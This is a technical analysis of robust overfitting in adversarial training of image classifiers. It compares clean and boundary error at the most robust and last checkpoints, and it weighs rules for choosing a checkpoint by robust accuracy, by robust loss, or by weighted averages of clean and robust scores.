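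Boundary error, the difference between robust error and clean error, rose from 11.4% after the first epoch to 27.2% at epoch 99, even though robust error fell by 20 points over the same period. When a network learns to classify an image correctly but an attack can still fool it, the image moves from clean error to boundary error, and robust error stays the same. Growing boundary error is therefore not a sign of harm by itself. But after epoch 105 robust error rose as well, which can only happen if the network starts to fail on attacked images that it used to get right.

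### Best and last checkpoints on other datasets

The logs cover only some of the runs, but Rice and colleagues also give clean errors for all their main experiments, in columns labelled "best" and "final". "Best" here almost certainly means the clean error of the most robust checkpoint, not the lowest clean error of the run. They say so for a similar table, and in most rows the final clean error is lower than the "best" one, which would be very unlikely if "best" were the minimum. The logs also support this reading, since a TRADES checkpoint with a robust error of 45.0% had a clean error of 15.8%, and the table pairs 45.0% with 15.9%.

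The table splits robust error, in per cent, into clean error and boundary error at the most robust and last checkpoints. "Last" is again a five-epoch average.

| Dataset and training | Norm | Clean, most robust | Clean, last | Boundary, most robust | Boundary, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PGD | L-infinity | 10.2 | 10.0 | 28.8 | 35.6 |
| SVHN, PGD | L2 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 18.0 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | L-infinity | 13.9 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 38.0 |
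| CIFAR-10, PGD | L2 | 11.3 | 11.0 | 17.1 | 20.1 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | L-infinity | 13.6 | 12.4 | 40.1 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | L2 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 18.7 | 21.7 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | L-infinity | 15.9 | 15.0 | 29.1 | 35.6 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | L-infinity | 47.3 | 45.9 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | L2 | 37.5 | 39.9 | 19.3 | 22.6 |
| ImageNet, PGD | L-infinity | 37.0 | 50.5 | 25.7 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet, PGD | L2 | 40.1 | 63.2 | 22.9 | 31.6 |

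In the first eight rows, clean error falls slightly while boundary error grows. For standard training on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity norm, clean error falls by 0.5 points and boundary error rises by 8.7, which together give the 8.2-point rise in robust error. On CIFAR-100 under the same norm, the changes are 1.4 and 8.1 points. (Rice and colleagues write that clean accuracy also got worse on CIFAR-100, but their figures show this only for the L2 norm.)

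The improvements in clean error are small. On SVHN they are 0.2 points, about as much as the clean error varies over the final epochs. The clean error at the most robust checkpoint also comes from a single epoch, and in the logs clean error often changes by a point or more from one epoch to the next. One such difference could easily be chance, but chance is less likely to explain improvements in eight similar experiments in a row.

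In the last three rows, clean and robust error both rise. On ImageNet, clean error accounts for 13.5 of the 22.8-point rise in robust error under the L-infinity norm and 23.1 of the 31.8-point rise under the L2 norm. Here the network is getting worse at recognising ordinary photographs, much as in classical overfitting. The final clean errors vary a lot, with standard deviations of 14.3 and 6.8 points, and these runs continued training existing models, so they are weak evidence about a normal run on ImageNet.

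The table leaves out one experiment, TRADES on CIFAR-10 under the L2 norm, because its figures look wrong or reflect poor settings. Clean error rises from 15.7% to 33.9%, while boundary error falls from 37.9% to 24.3%. The best robust error is 53.6%, compared with 28.4% for standard training against the same attack. Rice and colleagues could not find recommended settings for this case and reused those from standard training.

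Some training methods produce a gap in robust error between the best and last checkpoints without much growth in boundary error. With mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, clean error was 19.0% at the most robust checkpoint and 23.3% at the end, while boundary error fell from 27.3% to 25.8%. Rice and colleagues describe mixup's learning curves as much noisier than those of other methods, with robust error still falling during training. The most robust checkpoint probably came from an epoch in which the network happened to do unusually well on clean images too. A gap between the best and final robust error is therefore not always evidence of robust overfitting.

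### The distance between the two peaks

If the last checkpoint has a lower clean error than the most robust one, the latter cannot be the most accurate, but an intermediate checkpoint may be more accurate than either. The most accurate checkpoint could come anywhere in the run, so identifying it requires the scores for every epoch, which these figures do not include.

The next table does this for seven of the CIFAR-10 runs in which Rice and colleagues varied the learning rate. All seven use the 18-layer ResNet, ten-step PGD and a radius of 8/255. Each cell gives the epoch, followed by the clean and robust test errors in per cent. The test set has 10,000 images, so a difference of 0.01 percentage points is one image.

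| Learning rate | Most robust checkpoint | Most accurate checkpoint | Epochs apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, then 0.01 from epoch 60 | 64: 18.89, 47.37 | 109: 16.72, 51.91 | 45 |
| 0.1, then 0.01 from epoch 70 | 76: 16.84, 47.28 | 91: 16.60, 49.14 | 15 |
| 0.1, then 0.01 from epoch 80 | 83: 18.03, 46.91 | 93: 16.45, 48.79 | 10 |
| 0.1, then 0.01 from epoch 90 | 106: 17.65, 47.27 | 109: 16.50, 49.41 | 3 |
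| 0.1, then 0.006 from epoch 100 | 105: 18.61, 46.01 | 115: 15.67, 48.00 | 10 |
| 0.1, then 0.008 from epoch 100 | 105: 18.42, 46.11 | 115: 15.80, 48.57 | 10 |
| 0.3, then 0.01 from epoch 100 | 116: 21.86, 48.71 | 144: 18.58, 49.70 | 28 |

In every run, the most accurate checkpoint came 3 to 45 epochs later than the most robust one. On average, its clean error was 2.0 points lower and its robust error 2.3 points higher. Both differences are somewhat exaggerated because each checkpoint was chosen for having the lowest measured error, which is partly luck.

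The exact number of epochs between the two peaks matters less than their order. In the run that switched to 0.006, epoch 127 misclassified only two more clean images than epoch 115, so a small change in the test set could have moved the accuracy peak by 12 epochs. The robustness peak was even closer to a tie, with epoch 106 making one more robust error than epoch 105 but 147 fewer clean errors.

The seven runs are also not independent. They all used the same random seed, and some of the noise is shared. For example, clean error jumped at epoch 88 in each of the three runs that had already cut the learning rate by then. The two runs with peaks at epochs 105 and 115 differ only in the learning rate after the cut, so their agreement adds little evidence.

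The gap could be larger in a full-length run. In two of the seven runs, the most accurate checkpoint was the last one, so clean error might have fallen further with more training. These runs also stopped after 110 or 150 epochs and left out the second learning-rate cut of the standard 200-epoch schedule, and that cut could lower clean error again. In the ReBAT paper's tests, standard training was about three points more accurate at the last checkpoint than at the most robust one.

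The distance between the two peaks may differ in other implementations. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* compares the settings of Rice and colleagues with those of TRADES. The two differ in weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the starting point of the attack, and how the network normalises its internal values during the attack. Such differences changed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to about five points, more than the usual difference between the two peaks.

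### Whether the trade-off causes the difference

In all seven runs, the most accurate checkpoint came after the most robust one. If the trade-off between accuracy and robustness were responsible, we would expect the opposite order. Standard adversarial training minimises only the robust loss, so it should favour robustness wherever the two compete, making later checkpoints more robust and less accurate.

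The amount of robustness lost is also hard to explain as a trade-off for accuracy. In the TRADES experiments, reducing the weight on robustness from 5 to 1 raised clean accuracy by 5.3 points and lowered robust accuracy by 6.0, or about 1.1 points of robustness lost per point of accuracy gained. Between the most robust and last checkpoints of the main CIFAR-10 run, the network lost 8.2 points of robustness and gained 0.5 points of accuracy, or about 16 points lost per point gained. The networks and attacks differ between the two experiments, but not by enough to explain the gap between these rates.

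In five of the seven logged runs, some earlier checkpoint had both lower clean error and lower robust error than the last one. The clearest case is the run that cut the learning rate at epoch 70. Its most robust checkpoint misclassified one fewer clean image than the last checkpoint, and its robust error was 3.9 points lower. A trade-off between accuracy and robustness cannot explain the later loss of robustness, because the network's clean accuracy did not improve.

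Errors on the training images provide a more direct test. A network that had to give up robustness to become more accurate should do so on the images it trains on as well. These are the training errors, in per cent, for the run that switched to a rate of 0.006, with the test boundary error for comparison:

| Epochs | Clean, training | Robust, training | Boundary, training | Boundary, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
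| 100–109 | 14.8 | 42.7 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| 110–119 | 10.9 | 38.9 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| 120–129 | 8.4 | 36.5 | 28.1 | 31.9 |
| 130–139 | 6.8 | 34.9 | 28.1 | 33.2 |
| 140–149 | 5.6 | 33.5 | 27.8 | 33.8 |

On the training images, clean and robust error each fell by about nine points, and boundary error did not change. On the test images, clean error fell by only 1.2 points over the same epochs, while robust error rose by 3.4.

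The same contrast appears among the images the network classifies correctly when clean. Between the first and last rows, the share of these that an attack could make the network misclassify fell from 33% to 29% on the training images and rose from 35% to 41% on the test images. The network's growing accuracy on clean training images therefore does not fully explain why the boundary error on them stayed constant.

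The other logs show a similar but less tidy pattern. With a learning rate of 0.008 after the cut, boundary error rose by 4.9 points on test images and 0.6 on training images. In the run that started at 0.3, it rose by 4.1 points on test images and 1.7 on training images between the most robust and last checkpoints. Even in that run, robust training error fell by almost five points, so the network did not lose robustness on the training images.

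The steady fall in robust training error is partly built into the method, since adversarial training works by reducing the robust loss on training images. But it also supports the explanation that the network fails to generalise, because with unlimited training images the training and test errors would coincide, and test error would fall steadily too. Dong and colleagues cite a result by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) that a network can reach almost 100% robust accuracy on its training images while doing much worse on new ones. Such a network evidently has enough capacity to be both accurate and robust on the training set.

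The case against a trade-off is weakest for the first epochs after the cut. From epochs 100–109 to epochs 110–119, clean test error fell by 1.1 points while robust test error rose by 0.7, a trade-off rate close to that of TRADES. Over the next three blocks of ten epochs, robust error rose by another 2.8 points while clean error barely changed. The gap between the two peaks could therefore partly reflect a real trade-off between robustness and accuracy, even if most of the later decline in robustness does not.

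There may also be a trade-off before the cut. In the same run, robust error averaged 53.1% on training images and 53.4% on test images over epochs 90–99, so overfitting can explain almost none of the difference between checkpoints. The most robust checkpoint before the cut was epoch 61, with 25.5% clean error and 52.0% robust error. The most accurate was epoch 91, with 22.7% clean error and 52.9% robust error. But clean error then rose by more than four points in a single epoch, so the difference could just as well be noise from the high learning rate.

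Testing both checkpoints on the same training images, with fixed weights and the same attack, would help to distinguish these possibilities. The logged training errors are not precise enough for this, because they are averaged over an epoch in which the weights keep changing. If the more accurate checkpoint is also less robust on the training images, the network has probably traded robustness for accuracy. If it is less robust only on test images, the cause is that its robustness failed to generalise. Repeating the comparison with several random seeds would show whether the difference is more than noise.

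Another test is to add training images, which should shrink the gap if it comes from failed generalisation but not if it comes from a trade-off. When Rice and colleagues used robust self-training with 500,000 extra images, the smoothed robust test error stayed roughly flat instead of rising. This again suggests that failed generalisation is the main cause of the decline. But robust error varied over a range of almost ten points between epochs, so it is impossible to tell from this run whether the accuracy and robustness peaks moved closer together.

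## Choosing the checkpoint by robustness alone

Because robustness often peaks well before training ends, researchers usually keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. They call this early stopping, even when the run continues to the end. It is still normal practice. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports that in a benchmark of 21 fast adversarial training methods, the checkpoint for every method is chosen by accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images.

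### The procedure

1. Before training, set aside some labelled images, such as 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.
2. After each epoch, attack these images with PGD, using the current weights and the same threat model as in training, and count the errors.
3. If the count is the lowest so far, save the weights in place of the previously saved ones.
4. At the end of the run, load the saved weights and measure clean and robust accuracy on the test set.

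With $m$ held-out images, the rule picks the epoch

$$\hat t = \arg\min_t \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[f_{\theta_t}(x_i+\delta_i^{(t)}) \ne y_i\big]$$

where $\delta_i^{(t)}$ is the change that PGD finds for image $i$ against the weights $\theta_t$, and the bracket counts 1 for a wrong prediction.

Ten PGD steps on 1,000 images take 10,000 gradient computations. An epoch of training on the other 49,000 images takes 539,000, so the check adds about 2% to the computation. A single check with AutoAttack could take more computation than the training epoch.

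Some developers save time by ending the run once the score stops improving. Durgule stopped training adversarial models after seven epochs without improvement, though the score was clean validation accuracy. Stopping this way is risky when the learning rate falls in sudden steps. In one run, Rice and colleagues cut the learning rate to 0.006 at epoch 100. The lowest robust test error before the cut was 52.0%, at epoch 61, and it fell to 46.0% after the cut. A seven-epoch limit on that score would have ended the run by epoch 68, before the drop.

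### How many held-out images are enough

When Rice and colleagues tested the rule, the validation curve closely followed the test curve. The checkpoint chosen on 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images had a robust test error of 46.9%, which was 0.2 percentage points (about 20 of the 10,000 test images) above the lowest in the run. Both checkpoints had a clean error of 18.2%.

This is closer than one might expect from 1,000 images. The standard error of an error rate $p$ measured on $n$ images is

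$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.469 \times 0.531}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or about 1.6 percentage points. A 95% interval would run from roughly 44% to 50%, which covers most of the checkpoints after the learning-rate cut.

But choosing a checkpoint only requires knowing which one is better, and for that the same images serve much better than separate samples. If the validation set happens to contain many difficult images, every checkpoint scores worse on it and the order hardly changes. Only images on which two checkpoints disagree affect the comparison. If $a$ is the share that only the first misclassifies and $b$ the share that only the second does, the standard error of the difference is

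$$\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that one checkpoint makes 469 errors on 1,000 images and another makes 489, a difference of 2.0 points. If they were tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If both were tested on the same images, with 449 errors in common, 20 made only by the first checkpoint and 40 only by the second, the standard error would be 0.8 points and the difference would probably be real.

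PGD's random starting points also add some noise. When Pan compared checkpoints image by image on 1,000 validation images, the attack used the same random seed, and therefore the same starting perturbations, for every checkpoint.

A set of this size is enough to detect robust overfitting, but not to identify the exact peak. In the run with the cut to 0.006, 1,000 images would clearly show the 3.5-point rise in robust test error, but not differences of a few tenths of a point between neighbouring epochs. The rule therefore picks an epoch from a good part of the run, but which one it picks there is largely due to chance.

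### How the choice of checkpoint changed a comparison

In 2019, the TRADES paper reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers generally regarded as a substantial improvement on standard adversarial training. The figure came from an early checkpoint. The paper describes 100 epochs of training with learning-rate cuts at epochs 75 and 90, but its released code stops at epoch 76, just after the first cut. When Rice and colleagues ran all 100 epochs, the checkpoint after the first cut was the most robust.

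They then gave standard PGD training the same advantage, with the same 28-layer Wide ResNet, and kept its most robust checkpoint too. They measured robust error with two implementations of PGD, the one released with TRADES and their own, which is slightly stronger. The figures are percentages:

| Model | TRADES implementation | Rice and colleagues' implementation |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, as published | 43.4 | not given |
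| TRADES, rerun, best checkpoint | 44.1 | 45.0 |
| Standard PGD, best checkpoint | 42.3 | 43.2 |

Under either attack, standard training beats the rerun of TRADES by 1.8 points. In their introduction, Rice and colleagues instead compare their 43.2% with the published 43.4%, although the figure comparable to 43.4% is 42.3%. Their comparison mixes the two implementations and makes the methods look closer than they were.

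Depending on which checkpoints one compares, either method can come out ahead. These are robust errors from Rice and colleagues' main results:

| Checkpoints compared | Standard PGD | TRADES | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last for PGD, best for TRADES | 51.4 | 45.0 | TRADES better by 6.4 |
| Last for both | 51.4 | 50.6 | TRADES better by 0.8 |
| Best for both | 43.2 | 45.0 | PGD better by 1.8 |

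(Rice and colleagues give the 50.6% next to a best error of 44.1% in one place and 45.0% in another, so it is not certain which implementation produced it.)

Most of TRADES's apparent lead in the first row comes from comparing an early checkpoint with a late one, though TRADES may still help. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* points out that Rice and colleagues' standard training was much more robust than Mądry and colleagues' even without early stopping, so other settings must have helped it catch up. One candidate is weight decay, which was $5 \times 10^{-4}$ in Rice and colleagues' training and $2 \times 10^{-4}$ in TRADES. *Bag of Tricks* retrained TRADES with better settings and reported the best AutoAttack results at that time. A fair comparison has to match both the training settings and how the checkpoint is chosen.

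### Choosing on the test set

Both "best" checkpoints in the TRADES comparison were the ones with the lowest test error. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing checkpoints this way leaks information from the test set, and urge researchers to use validation sets instead. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) still defines its "best" score as the highest robust test accuracy reached during training.

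For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the 0.2-point gap in Rice and colleagues' experiment suggests that choosing by robustness alone does little harm. This may not hold in other fields. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, studied systems that detect intrusions from records of computer activity. They trained 160 models in four configurations and evaluated seven checkpoints of each. Choosing the last checkpoint instead of the one with the best test score lowered the average detection score by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, but did not change the order of the detectors.

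Moon and colleagues tested whether the earlier checkpoints were better in general by choosing each model's epoch from the average test scores of the other 39 models in its configuration. The results were within 0.04 of those for the last checkpoint. No single epoch was much better in general, and most of the advantage came from picking whichever epoch suited each model. In adversarial training, by contrast, the epochs just after a learning-rate cut are more robust, and the test set contains 10,000 images. Both probably help to keep the bias small.

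Comparing the best epochs can still favour a method whose robustness fluctuates. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 extra images, the lowest robust test error was 40.2%, while the last five epochs averaged 47.1% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Sampling error on 10,000 images is only about 0.5 points, so the network's robustness must have changed from epoch to epoch. Using a validation set could therefore help pick one of the good epochs, but keeping the last checkpoint might give a much less robust network.

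### Reporting the best and last checkpoints together

Reporting both the best and the last checkpoint shows whether a new training method makes the best checkpoint more robust, reduces the decline afterwards, or both. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports both for BETA-AT, which formulates adversarial training as a bilevel problem, with one optimisation nested inside another. With early stopping on a validation set, BETA-AT performed about as well as the methods it was compared with. At the last checkpoint it was significantly more robust, because it avoided robust overfitting. A developer who already saves the best checkpoint would mainly gain convenience from using BETA-AT.

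A small gap between best and final robust accuracy is not enough to recommend a method. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation* uses this gap to measure how well a method prevents overfitting, but a network that never becomes very robust has little robust accuracy to lose. Rice and colleagues could remove the gap with a strong penalty on large weights, but this lowered robust accuracy throughout training. The gap is informative only when reported with the best checkpoint's robust accuracy and the clean accuracy of both checkpoints.

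### Robust accuracy or robust loss

The same procedure can use robust loss instead of robust accuracy. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, calculated both on 1,024 validation images attacked with twenty-step PGD and kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy.

Loss uses more information than the error rate, since it depends on whether the network missed the correct class by a little or a lot. But it also rises when the network becomes more confident in its existing mistakes, as in Stutz and colleagues' run. A developer who selects by loss will therefore tend to choose an earlier checkpoint, or reject one that makes fewer errors.

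Whether to select a checkpoint by robust accuracy or by robust loss depends on how the classifier will be used. If only the predicted class matters, accuracy is the right measure. If another system relies on the predicted probabilities, for example to send uncertain cases to a person, confident mistakes do more harm, and loss should be considered too. Some overconfidence is easy to correct after training by dividing all the network's logits by a constant. Without this correction, selecting by loss can reject a more accurate checkpoint because of the scale of its logits.

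### The attack used for selection

After catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under three-step PGD can be as misleading as accuracy under FGSM. Pan followed an FGSM-trained ResNet-18 through such a collapse, evaluating it every few dozen batches. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. Clean accuracy also rose, from 73% to 80%, over the 100 batches in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. A developer choosing by clean accuracy or three-step PGD would have preferred the failed network, but could have used ten-step PGD to identify the earlier, more robust checkpoint.

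Pan also uses the validation score to intervene during training. If accuracy under ten-step PGD falls too far below its previous best, the method replaces the weights with their moving average, which had stayed robust. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this safeguard, and none did with it. The safeguard needs no extra attacks because the selection procedure already computes this score.

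More attack steps do not always help, as Croce and Hein found. Brooks and colleagues trained networks to keep images far from the decision boundary and evaluated them with AutoAttack and with one of its four attacks, APGD on cross-entropy. These were two of their CIFAR-10 networks, with accuracies in per cent:

| Training method | Clean | APGD on cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate margin with exponential loss | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
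| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

The first network looks much better on clean accuracy and under APGD, but AutoAttack defeats it on nearly every image. APGD and AutoAttack give nearly the same results on DyART, a more elaborate method that computes how the distance to the boundary changes with the weights.

Smaller disagreements occur in ordinary adversarial training. *Bag of Tricks* tested a method that shortens the training attack on images that already fool the network. In one version, clean accuracy on an 18-layer ResNet rose from 82.52% to 86.56%. Accuracy under ten-step PGD hardly changed, from 53.58% to 53.22%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.51% to 46.04%. Someone judging by PGD alone would think the method improved clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness.

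Such large disagreements are less likely within one standard PGD run, but it is still reasonable to rank checkpoints with PGD during training and then run AutoAttack on the top few at the end, also on validation images. If AutoAttack changes their order a lot, the PGD ranking was unreliable.

### When robustness alone is a good criterion

The main argument for the rule is that robustness is the purpose of adversarial training. A developer who cared only about clean images would use ordinary training, which takes less compute and gives higher clean accuracy. The rule also avoids a large loss of robustness while giving up little clean accuracy, often less than a point compared with the last checkpoint. In the main CIFAR-10 run, the most robust checkpoint is 8.2 points more robust than the last one and 0.5 points less accurate on clean images. Counting all errors equally, it makes fewer mistakes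 overall than the last checkpoint once attackers alter more than about 6% of the inputs.

Selecting by clean accuracy can yield a network with almost no robustness. In their hyperparameter search for DyART, Brooks and colleagues also selected the network with the highest clean validation accuracy. It correctly classified 84.89% of clean test images, 12 points more than the most robust network, but only 0.01% under AutoAttack.

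The argument against the rule is that it ignores clean accuracy, so it sets no limit on how much clean accuracy can be lost. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, compared two adversarially trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, one selected for accuracy under PGD and the other for clean accuracy. The two models were probably checkpoints from the same run.

| Selected for | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
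|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 77% | 46% |
| Clean accuracy | 83% | 42% |

Here the more robust network loses six points of clean accuracy and gains four points of robust accuracy. If all errors do equal harm, it is the better choice only when attackers alter more than 60% of the inputs. Few systems are attacked that often, though a successful attack may do more damage than an ordinary mistake.

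Pinot and colleagues nevertheless had a good reason to prefer the more robust checkpoint. Their defence chooses at random between two classifiers for each input, and the second is trained on adversarial examples made against the first. The pair reached a robust accuracy of 55% when the first classifier was the more robust checkpoint and 52% when it was the more accurate one. Clean accuracy was 80% in both cases.

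Clean accuracy matters most when two checkpoints are almost equally robust. In the run with the cut to 0.006, someone choosing by robustness alone would pick epoch 105 over epoch 106 because of a single test image, and would lose about 1.5 points of clean accuracy.

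## Choosing the checkpoint by an average of clean and robust loss

To account for clean performance as well, one can average the clean and robust loss on validation images and keep the checkpoint with the lowest average. Which checkpoint this selects depends on how much weight each term gets and on whether the average combines losses or error rates.

### The rule

Let $L_{\text{clean}}(t)$ and $L_{\text{rob}}(t)$ be the clean and robust loss on held-out images after epoch $t$. The rule keeps the checkpoint from epoch

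$$\hat t = \arg\min_t \big[\,w\,L_{\text{clean}}(t) + (1-w)\,L_{\text{rob}}(t)\,\big]$$

where $w$ is between 0 and 1. Setting $w = 1/2$ gives the plain average, $w = 0$ selects by robust loss alone and $w = 1$ by clean loss alone. A developer who already attacks the validation images after each epoch needs only one more run of the network per image to get the clean loss.

If attackers alter a share $1-w$ of a deployed network's inputs, using the same attack and threat model as in validation, the weighted average estimates the network's average loss in use. With error rates in place of losses, it estimates the share of wrong answers. The plain average corresponds to a system in which attackers alter half of all inputs.

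The rule seems to be rare in published work, and a brief search found no paper that selects adversarially trained checkpoints by average loss. The nearest match was *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), on detecting attempts to fool face-recognition cameras. To choose one checkpoint for several datasets, it uses the equally weighted mean of the validation losses, but those losses come from different datasets, not from clean and attacked versions of the same images.

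Averages of clean and robust loss are more common as training objectives than as rules for choosing a checkpoint. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the two losses equal weight in 2014, and Durgule did the same in 2026 but chose the checkpoint by clean validation accuracy. The average-loss rule would suit a network trained this way well, since it applies the training objective to new images. Standard adversarial training minimises only the robust loss, so the clean loss in the average would be a term that was not in the training objective.

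Other researchers track the two losses without averaging them. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, plotted clean and adversarial validation loss separately while training a small network on MNIST with FGSM. They also tracked the ratio of adversarial to clean loss under the training attack, which fell below 1 after about 2,000 training steps, meaning that FGSM was making images easier for the network to classify. An average of the two losses would then have been lower than the clean loss, and would have made a failing network look good.

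Vivek and Babu noticed the failure because they had made their adversarial validation images by attacking a separate, normally trained network, and the loss on those images began to rise when the ratio began to fall. Such images are usually a weaker test than a direct PGD attack, but the network being trained cannot learn to disrupt the attack that produces them.

### Averages of accuracy

The same average with accuracies in place of losses is called Weighted Robust Accuracy:

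$$A_w = w\,A_{\text{clean}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{rob}}$$

Papers often call Weighted Robust Accuracy with equal weights the mean. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (Zhao, Wang and Wei, 2023) used it both to score networks and to choose checkpoints. The paper's method, B-MTARD, trains a student network with two teachers, an accurate one for clean images and a robust one for attacked images. For every method compared, the paper reports the checkpoint with the highest mean. Within adversarial training, this is the closest published rule to choosing a checkpoint by average loss, though it averages accuracies instead of losses.

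Two other papers report the mean but select the checkpoint by robustness alone. Wang and Liu kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD, so that AutoAttack would not influence the selection. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used ten-step PGD in the same way.

A network's reported mean may then not be the highest of its run. In one of Wang and Liu's experiments on CIFAR-100 under the L2 norm, the selected checkpoints averaged 65.54% clean accuracy and 40.26% under AutoAttack, for a mean of 52.90%. The last checkpoints averaged 66.81% and 40.61%, for a mean of 53.71%, but their PGD accuracy was 0.3 points lower.

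### The break-even weight

Suppose a later checkpoint has gained $a$ points of clean accuracy and lost $b$ points of robust accuracy compared with an earlier one. Its weighted accuracy is higher when $wa > (1-w)b$, or

$$w > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

In Rice and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 run, the most robust checkpoint had 86.1% clean and 56.8% robust accuracy, a mean of 71.5%. The last checkpoint had 86.6% and 48.6%, a mean of 67.6%. The gain in clean accuracy, $a$, is 0.5 points and the loss in robust accuracy, $b$, is 8.2, so the last checkpoint is better only if the weight on clean accuracy, $w$, exceeds 8.2/8.7, or about 0.94. Choosing between these two checkpoints by an equal average therefore gives the same result as choosing by robust accuracy alone.

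However, the last checkpoint of a run with robust overfitting is a weak baseline. The most accurate checkpoint usually comes earlier, before robustness has fallen so far. The next table compares that checkpoint with the most robust one in the seven logged CIFAR-10 runs, with gains and losses in percentage points.

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy gained | Robust accuracy lost | Break-even $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
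| 0.1, then 0.01 from epoch 60 | 2.17 | 4.54 | 0.68 |
| 0.1, then 0.01 from epoch 70 | 0.24 | 1.86 | 0.89 |
| 0.1, then 0.01 from epoch 80 | 1.58 | 1.88 | 0.54 |
| 0.1, then 0.01 from epoch 90 | 1.15 | 2.14 | 0.65 |
| 0.1, then 0.006 from epoch 100 | 2.94 | 1.99 | 0.40 |
| 0.1, then 0.008 from epoch 100 | 2.62 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| 0.3, then 0.01 from epoch 100 | 3.28 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

With equal weights, the more accurate checkpoint has the lower average loss in the last three runs, and the more robust one does in the other four. In two runs, the break-even weight is within 0.05 of one half, so a slightly different set of test images could have reversed the choice.

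The rule can also pick a checkpoint that is neither the most accurate nor the most robust. In the run with the cut to 0.006, it picked epoch 106, which had an average error of 31.6%, compared with 32.3% for epoch 105, the most robust, and 31.8% for epoch 115, the most accurate. Averaging is most useful here because epochs 105 and 106 were almost equally robust, so the clean score decided between them.

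Training methods that reduce robust overfitting make it more likely that the chosen checkpoint comes from later in training. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (Gowda, Zonooz and Arani, 2024) compiles scores for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, largely from earlier papers. The accuracies are in per cent.

| Training method | Clean, best | Clean, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last | Break-even $w$ |
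|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 82.50 | 83.99 | 48.21 | 42.46 | 0.79 |
| TRADES | 81.19 | 82.48 | 49.03 | 46.80 | 0.63 |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.35 | 82.79 | 50.59 | 49.62 | 0.69 |
| IDBH (data augmentation) | 83.96 | 84.92 | 50.74 | 49.99 | 0.44 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 83.33 | 84.39 | 50.57 | 49.95 | 0.37 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 84.51 | 85.40 | 49.87 | 49.72 | 0.14 |

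The equally weighted average of clean and robust accuracy is higher at the best checkpoint for the first three methods and at the last checkpoint for the other three, whose clean accuracy rises by about a point between the two checkpoints while robustness hardly falls. The differences in the average are small. For adversarial weight perturbation, it is 66.95% at the best checkpoint and 67.17% at the last, a difference that could be due to chance.

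### What changes with loss

Averaging losses can reverse a choice made by averaging errors, because loss also depends on confidence. This invented example has two classes and two checkpoints:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 10% | 6% |
| Robust error | 25% | 27% |
| Average error | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Clean loss | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Robust loss | 0.61 | 1.09 |
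| Average loss | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The earlier network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on clean images it gets right and 0.3 on those it gets wrong. Under attack, these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.25. The later network is much more confident. Its probabilities are 0.98 and 0.05 on clean images, and 0.95 and 0.02 under attack.

The later checkpoint has the lower average error at any $w$ above 0.33, including equal weights, but it has the lower average loss only if $w$ exceeds 0.80. Nearly all of its robust loss (1.06 out of 1.09) comes from the 27% of attacked images that it misclassifies. Robust error rose by only two points, but the loss per mistake became far larger.

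The average also depends mostly on whichever loss varies more between checkpoints. In the example, clean loss differs by 0.12 and robust loss by 0.48, so the checkpoint with the lower robust loss has the lower average even though the weights are equal. Because clean loss cannot fall below zero, a later checkpoint cannot have the lower equally weighted average once its robust loss, which has no upper limit, has risen by more than the earlier checkpoint's clean loss.

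Robust overfitting can easily raise robust loss that much. In Stutz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, robust test loss rose to about 4. If its lowest value was below 2.3, the loss of a uniform guess among ten classes, it rose by at least 1.7. A network that classifies over 80% of clean images correctly would normally have a clean loss much lower than 1.7, so a later fall in clean loss could not offset that rise. Selecting by the plain average would then have given an early checkpoint however much clean accuracy improved later, with a result little different from selecting by robust loss alone.

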